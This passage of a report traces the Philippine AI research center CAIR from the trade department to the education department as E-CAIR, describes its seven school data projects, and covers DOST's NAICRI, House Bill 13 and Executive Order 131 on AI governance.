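The change of ownership meant that DTI no longer had to wait for the conglomerates, a wait that had delayed the project since 2021. But CAIR also lost the protection from political change that Lopez had wanted, because it was now a small unit of a government department and the law that funded CAIR did not mention it.

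The center's services differed less from the 2021 plan than its budget did. Legara told the exporters that CAIR had full-time data scientists who could build a solution for a firm that brought a problem and its data, and that it could lend staff and computing power. This was the most useful part of the 2021 plan for a small company, and it required neither a supercomputer nor a national data store. DTI had also shifted to something like Legarda's October 2023 advice to begin the work without waiting for a building. But six people could help only a few firms at a time, and CAIR had no data center to reduce the large companies' advantage.

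### What CAIR produced under DTI

CAIR's best-documented activity in this period is its first "AI and Digitization Roadshow for MSMEs", held at a Manila hotel on 21 October 2024. Two companies, the hair-removal chain Lay Bare and Jeremiah 29 11 Corporation, described how they used AI. Monterola joined a panel discussion. According to DTI (2024), Sebastian Ibañez said events would follow in the Visayas and Mindanao, the central and southern islands.

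The roadshow gave owners some of the local examples they had lacked, but DTI did not describe either company as a client of CAIR or report attendance, costs or savings. The roadshow is evidence that the center was reaching out to small firms, but not that it had built anything for them.

Legara's talk to the exporters suggests why such work might have been slow. The obstacles she listed included missing data, cost, lack of expertise and resistance within companies. Many small firms still kept their records in notebooks, she said, so there was nothing to train a model on. CAIR was looking for partners to help the firms type the records into a computer.

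There seems to be no public record that CAIR completed either of the two industry projects Pascual had planned for 2024, or that it earned any revenue before its transfer in February 2025. By then it had existed for less than eight months, a short time to hire people, agree on access to a company's data and build a working system.

The evidence for government projects is a little better. The Department of Education launched the center under its new name on 20 February 2025 and listed several projects as already under way (DepEd, 2025). They included using computer vision to screen for malnourished pupils, mapping natural hazards around schools and improving the distribution of education vouchers. Some of these probably began while the center was still under DTI, and they may have included the two government projects that Pascual had promised.

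Sebastian Ibañez (2025) presented seven of the center's projects that June in *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science*. All were in education, and none were for industry. He was introducing the center's work for its new department, so he may have left out anything it had done for companies.

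## Transfer to the education department and a second national center, 2025 to 2026

Alfredo Pascual stepped down as trade secretary on 31 July 2024, four weeks after he launched CAIR, and Cristina Roque succeeded him. The Department of Education (DepEd), which runs the public schools, took over the center and relaunched it on 20 February 2025 as the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR).

### Why DTI gave the center up

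Education Secretary Sonny Angara told reporters at the launch that the center used to be under DTI, "but it seems like it's no longer a priority under the current administration". He had decided his department could use it, as Chi reported in *'This is the future': DepEd sets up AI hub*. Marcos was already president when CAIR opened, so Angara presumably meant the new leadership at DTI.

In April, Roque gave a different reason, saying that "research does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise, according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025). Her explanation is hard to reconcile with Roadmap 2.0, which DTI had launched nine months earlier. A slide by Sebastian Ibañez, the center's deputy head, lists DTI among the agencies responsible for five of the roadmap's seven imperatives, and DepEd for one. Even if research did not belong at DTI, the science department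 (DOST) was a more obvious home than DepEd, since it already ran a computing center for researchers. Angara's account, that DTI had lost interest and he wanted the center, is more convincing. He had also co-written the law that funded it.

Funding may have been a factor, though neither secretary gave it as a reason. CAIR's two-year subsidy would have run out in mid-2026, and DTI would then have had to ask the budget department again for a place in the annual budget.

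On 15 April 2025, Roque gave DepEd ten high-powered computers, which Malaya described as laptops. DTI had bought them through its Tatak Pinoy program, and the full transfer was due by June, according to the Daily Guardian's *DTI, DepEd Launch AI Program to Modernize Education* (2025). Roque called the donation "sharing the government's limited resources for optimum use".

The Southeast Asian Ministers of Education Organization (SEAMEO), an intergovernmental body, was also involved, but its exact role is unclear. Chi wrote that a partnership with SEAMEO had "secured" the center's place in DepEd. In its launch release, DepEd (2025) said only that the partnership aimed to make the Philippines the region's hub for AI in education and to spread tools that other countries could use. Neither account mentions any money, staff or facilities contributed by SEAMEO.

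### Who moved with it

At least four of the six people DTI had named at CAIR's launch moved to DepEd, giving it a working team that was probably more valuable than the computers. Legara became E-CAIR's managing director and thanked Angara for "adopting" the center. Ibañez stayed on as her deputy, and Jose Marie Antonio Minoza and Sebastian Felipe Bundoc continued as data scientists.

By June 2025 Aldaba had also moved to DepEd, as a strategic adviser, but her subject was still industry. In her slides *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Transformation*, dated 11 June, Aldaba (2025) argued that AI should be part of an updated industrial policy. She wanted public-private partnerships to give start-ups, universities and MSMEs shared access to powerful computers. She also proposed research grants, regulatory sandboxes and a national AI marketplace where firms could find ready-trained models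 and anonymized data. Her foreign examples were India's shared pool of 10,000 graphics processors and South Korea's "Data Dam", which gives companies access to training data.

These separate programs together cover much of N-CAIR's original mandate. The slides do not mention E-CAIR or specify who would run the computers or the marketplace.

Some of her evidence suggests that many firms were not ready for either. In a 2019 DTI survey, most small manufacturers made low or very low use of technology. Among small cacao and coffee businesses, only four in ten used mechanized equipment.

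### Seven tools for schools

E-CAIR's first program consisted of seven projects, which DTI and DepEd said in April 2025 would roll out in June.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| SALIKSEEK | Answer common questions with generative AI |
| TALINO | Match donors with schools that need help |
| PAARAL | Find gaps in subsidies for private schooling |
| DUNONG | Analyze results of the qualifying exam for school heads |
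| SABAY | Screen pupils for disabilities |
| SIGLA | Screen pupils for stunting and low weight |
| LIGTAS | Map natural hazards around schools |

The center's staff explained two of these at a forum on 11 June, according to PIDS (2025), a government research institute that co-hosted the event. PAARAL deals with a program that relieves crowded public schools by paying for some students to attend private ones. The team uses open data on roads and school locations to build a network of schools linked by road distance. Officials can then see which public schools have a private alternative within reach and compare the fees there with the subsidy.

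Bundoc said that students still needed an average of ₱20,000 of their own money on top of a ₱9,000 subsidy. On those figures, the subsidy covers less than a third of the cost, so a family may live next to a private school with empty places and be unable to afford it. The average can be calculated from a list of fees, but the network adds the location of families who have no affordable school nearby, so that DepEd could raise the subsidy there or build more classrooms.

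LIGTAS combines satellite data with records from DepEd and the state weather bureau to estimate each school's exposure to floods, landslides and extreme heat. The team then links these risks to pupils' reading scores. If a school floods often and its pupils read poorly, officials might give it priority for repairs or prepare lessons for pupils to do at home. The link is useful for deciding which schools to look at first, but it doesn't prove that floods cause the poor reading, because schools on dangerous land may also serve poorer families.

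Angara also said AI could learn from past cases to spot voucher fraud. DepEd was investigating a dozen private schools that had allegedly claimed vouchers for students who did not exist. The fraud detection tool would be different from the PAARAL that Bundoc presented, and it would need reliable records of earlier fraud. At the launch, Representative Roman Romulo, who chaired the House committee on basic education, urged DepEd to collect better data and warned it not to lose sight of "reading, reading, reading".

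#### Results by 2026

In February 2026 DepEd listed three of the seven among its AI programs: TALINO, DUNONG and SALIKSEEK. Two seemed to have changed. SALIKSEEK, which DepEd and DTI had first described as a way to answer the public's questions faster, now gave DepEd staff quick access to education data. DUNONG had gone from analyzing the school heads' exam to automating it, according to Manila Bulletin's *DepEd promotes safe, responsible AI in Philippine schools with NAICRI launch* (2026).

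DepEd's description suggests that these three were in use, or close to it, but it gave no figures for users, error rates or savings. It did not mention the tools that screen children, which are the most sensitive of the seven. A screening tool can do harm by missing a malnourished child or wrongly flagging a healthy one, so its error rate matters more than whether it has launched. DepEd's new AI guidelines require a privacy assessment before any such system goes into use.

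DepEd gave no budget or staff numbers for E-CAIR in its launch release or in that February 2026 account. Neither department said how much of CAIR's ₱70 million moved with the center.

### What happened to the industrial work

DepEd never announced that it was dropping the center's work for industry. In its launch release, the department promised to work with "industry partners" on tools for the "public and private sectors". Ibañez's slides from June 2025 still described the center's mission as raising industry competitiveness and its vision as attracting "top-tier multinational companies". They also included the Kearney forecast, with a note that it had risen to $120 billion.

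In practice, very little of that mandate remained. All seven projects served schools. DepEd's launch release did not mention tailored projects for companies, free help for small firms or the research contracts that Pascual had hoped would replace the subsidy. The center still aimed to train workers, but a small manufacturer with an equipment problem no longer had an obvious reason to contact it.

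DTI said at the handover that it still planned to explore AI for MSMEs, though it had just transferred the data scientists who could have built it.

The move solved some problems the center had faced under DTI. Small firms often had little money and no usable records, whereas DepEd had data on a whole school system and could pay from its own budget. A tool that works in one school can also serve thousands of others, while a model for one factory may be useless in the next. DepEd was probably a better client than any MSME CAIR could have found. These are reasons for DepEd to have a data science team, but DTI had set up the center to help companies.

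### The science department's center

DOST launched the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI) at the Manila Hotel on 26 February 2026. The department's computing institute, DOST-ASTI, described three functions in *Launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation* (2026). NAICRI would coordinate research priorities, partnerships and standards across government, universities and industry. It would provide shared computing, storage and networks. It would also offer software platforms and reusable templates that agencies could adapt for health, farming, disaster response or traffic.

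#### Computing

NAICRI builds on services that DOST already had. The most important is the Computing and Archiving Research Environment, which has given students and researchers free use of supercomputers, cloud computing and data storage since 2014. Scientists use it for work such as weather modeling and genetics. A separate high-speed network connects universities and government agencies to each other and to research networks abroad. DOST also runs DIMER, an online library of AI models built in the Philippines, which was still in public testing in 2026.

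When DTI proposed in 2021 that N-CAIR should have its own supercomputers and a National Research Cloud, DOST had already been offering researchers free computing for seven years. Extending that service might have been cheaper than building a new one, although DTI also wanted its cloud to serve small firms. DOST's approach avoids building a duplicate service, but the department did not say how much computing power NAICRI would have. At the launch, Science Secretary Renato Solidum listed "limited advanced computing power" among the country's problems.

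iTANONG, one of the tools meant to be shared across agencies, answers questions that officials type in English, Tagalog or a mixture of the two, such as how many clinics in a province flooded last year. It turns the question into a database query or, if the information is in documents, finds the relevant passages and answers from those. It can run on an agency's own computers, so private data need not be sent elsewhere. Another agency can connect the same tool to its own records without paying for a new one.

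#### The case for a permanent institution

Solidum said that AI work in the Philippines had been "opportunistic rather than orchestrated", with promising projects but "no single institution to align them", according to GMA News' *DOST launches AI research hub, says PH not behind in AI adaptation*. In DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes*, Franz de Leon, who heads the computing institute, said that the challenge had been continuity rather than ambition. He said many earlier projects were technically sound but depended on temporary funding or particular teams.

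CAIR's history supports him. The center relied on a sympathetic secretary and a two-year subsidy, and it lost its original purpose within months of the secretary leaving.

But NAICRI has some of the same weaknesses. DOST set it up under a research program called ACABAI-PH, whose core project runs for three years. DOST's two accounts of the center give no budget and cite no law that created it. A later secretary could presumably reorganize it as easily as Roque gave up CAIR, although DOST says it will outlast "political cycles" and individual projects. Its best protection may be the older services it builds on. The supercomputing facility was already 12 years old when NAICRI opened, and researchers would notice if it closed.

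DOST also seemed undecided about the center's technical ambitions. On its launch page, it complained of the country's limited capacity to build "sovereign frontier-scale AI models" (very large models under national control). But Solidum told reporters that the Philippines was not competing to develop large language models and that its advantage would be "a sovereign dataset". His goal is more realistic for a country short of computing power and specialists. It also fits the projects DOST chose to show, such as a traffic system trained to identify jeepneys and tricycles, which foreign models recognize poorly. DOST planned to start pilot-testing that system in the program's second year.

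#### Whether it succeeded N-CAIR

DOST does not present NAICRI as N-CAIR's successor. Its two accounts of the center do not mention N-CAIR, CAIR or DTI. One calls NAICRI the country's "first institutional anchor" for AI research, although DTI had launched CAIR as a national hub in July 2024. NAICRI carries out DOST's own plan, the National AI Strategy for the Philippines, rather than DTI's roadmap.

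Angara attended the launch, and DepEd said that NAICRI would complement its work. The two centers could help each other. LIGTAS already uses data from DOST's weather bureau, and E-CAIR's small team could use DOST's computers. Neither department announced such an arrangement at the launch.

The two designs have much in common, including national computing, pooled data and an interest in farming and disasters. They differ most in who runs them and whom they mainly serve. Companies were to run N-CAIR and pay for its services, whereas NAICRI is a government body that mainly offers infrastructure to agencies and researchers. NAICRI's data plans are also narrower, since the data platform featured at its launch combines DOST's own datasets, while N-CAIR was to hold private data as well.

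Small firms are still among NAICRI's intended users. DOST's AI program trained more than 400 researchers, officials and MSME practitioners in its first year and is developing tools that require no coding. Another DOST institute is building a system to identify fabrics from images, for textile producers who cannot afford laboratory tests. This is close to what DTI had in mind in 2021. But a workshop that wants to predict breakdowns would still need someone to fit a model to its machines. DOST offers training and templates for this, while CAIR under DTI had offered to send a data scientist.

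### House Bill 13

The proposal most like N-CAIR after 2025 was House Bill 13, which Ferdinand Martin Romualdez, Andrew Julian Romualdez and Jude Acidre introduced in Congress on 30 June 2025. It revived a bill that two other representatives had filed in the previous Congress, and would regulate AI and create a National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (NCAIR). Policy Observatory's *An Act Establishing a Regulatory Framework* (2025) reproduces the text.

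Several passages of the bill resemble the 2021 roadmap. It calls for a National Data Center, and NCAIR would help companies create products with AI, reduce waste and predict what their operations will need. NCAIR would also have to improve the skills of workers whose jobs AI might replace, a task that DTI had mostly left to other agencies.

The bill would place NCAIR under the communications department instead of bringing back private leadership. That department's secretary would chair a 15-member board. DTI would have one seat, industry and professional groups three, and advocacy groups three. The chair would choose the six group representatives from lists of nominees and decide the center's size and structure.

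NCAIR would have an unusually broad role as the country's "primary policy-making and research body" for AI. The same bill would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence to make policy and a separate regulatory board, so three new bodies would have overlapping authority. Companies might also hesitate to share their problems and data with a research center that helps write the rules they have to follow.

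NCAIR's funding would come from the annual budget, and the bill sets no amount. A law would give the center the permanence that CAIR lacked, but its sponsors would still have to secure money every year through the budget process, in which DTI had failed twice. The bill does not provide for the center to charge and keep fees. Staff would be mainly Filipino scientists on civil service pay, which would make it hard to compete with private employers or attract the foreign experts DTI had wanted.

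Policy Observatory lists the bill as pending since 29 July 2025. In March 2026 it was one of six bills in the two chambers that proposed an AI council, according to *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), an explainer on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The bill predates NAICRI and does not mention E-CAIR. If Congress passed it unchanged, the country would have three government AI centers under three departments.

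### Executive Order 131

On 12 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, Marcos signed Executive Order 131, which adopted a national AI governance framework and created a National Artificial Intelligence Council to coordinate it. The council reports to the president. The executive secretary, who runs the president's office, chairs it, and the planning secretary is vice-chair, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026).

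In a passage quoted in TechPinas' *Philippines Establishes National AI Governance Framework* (2026), the order describes the framework as a guide for policy, regulation, "institutional development" and training. Institutional development could include research centers, but neither that passage nor the order's description of the council's job names one, which leaves open whether NAICRI or E-CAIR has a formal role under the order. The framework builds on DOST's AI strategy, which the government approved in May 2025, so NAICRI is at least closer to current policy than anything from DTI's roadmaps.

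Two months before the signing, Inquirer's *AI governance framework coming* reported that DOST and the communications department would continue to run AI programs across sectors. It did not mention DTI or DepEd, but both have a place on the new council, which includes officials responsible for trade, education and science. The council also has one private-sector representative, whom the president appoints.
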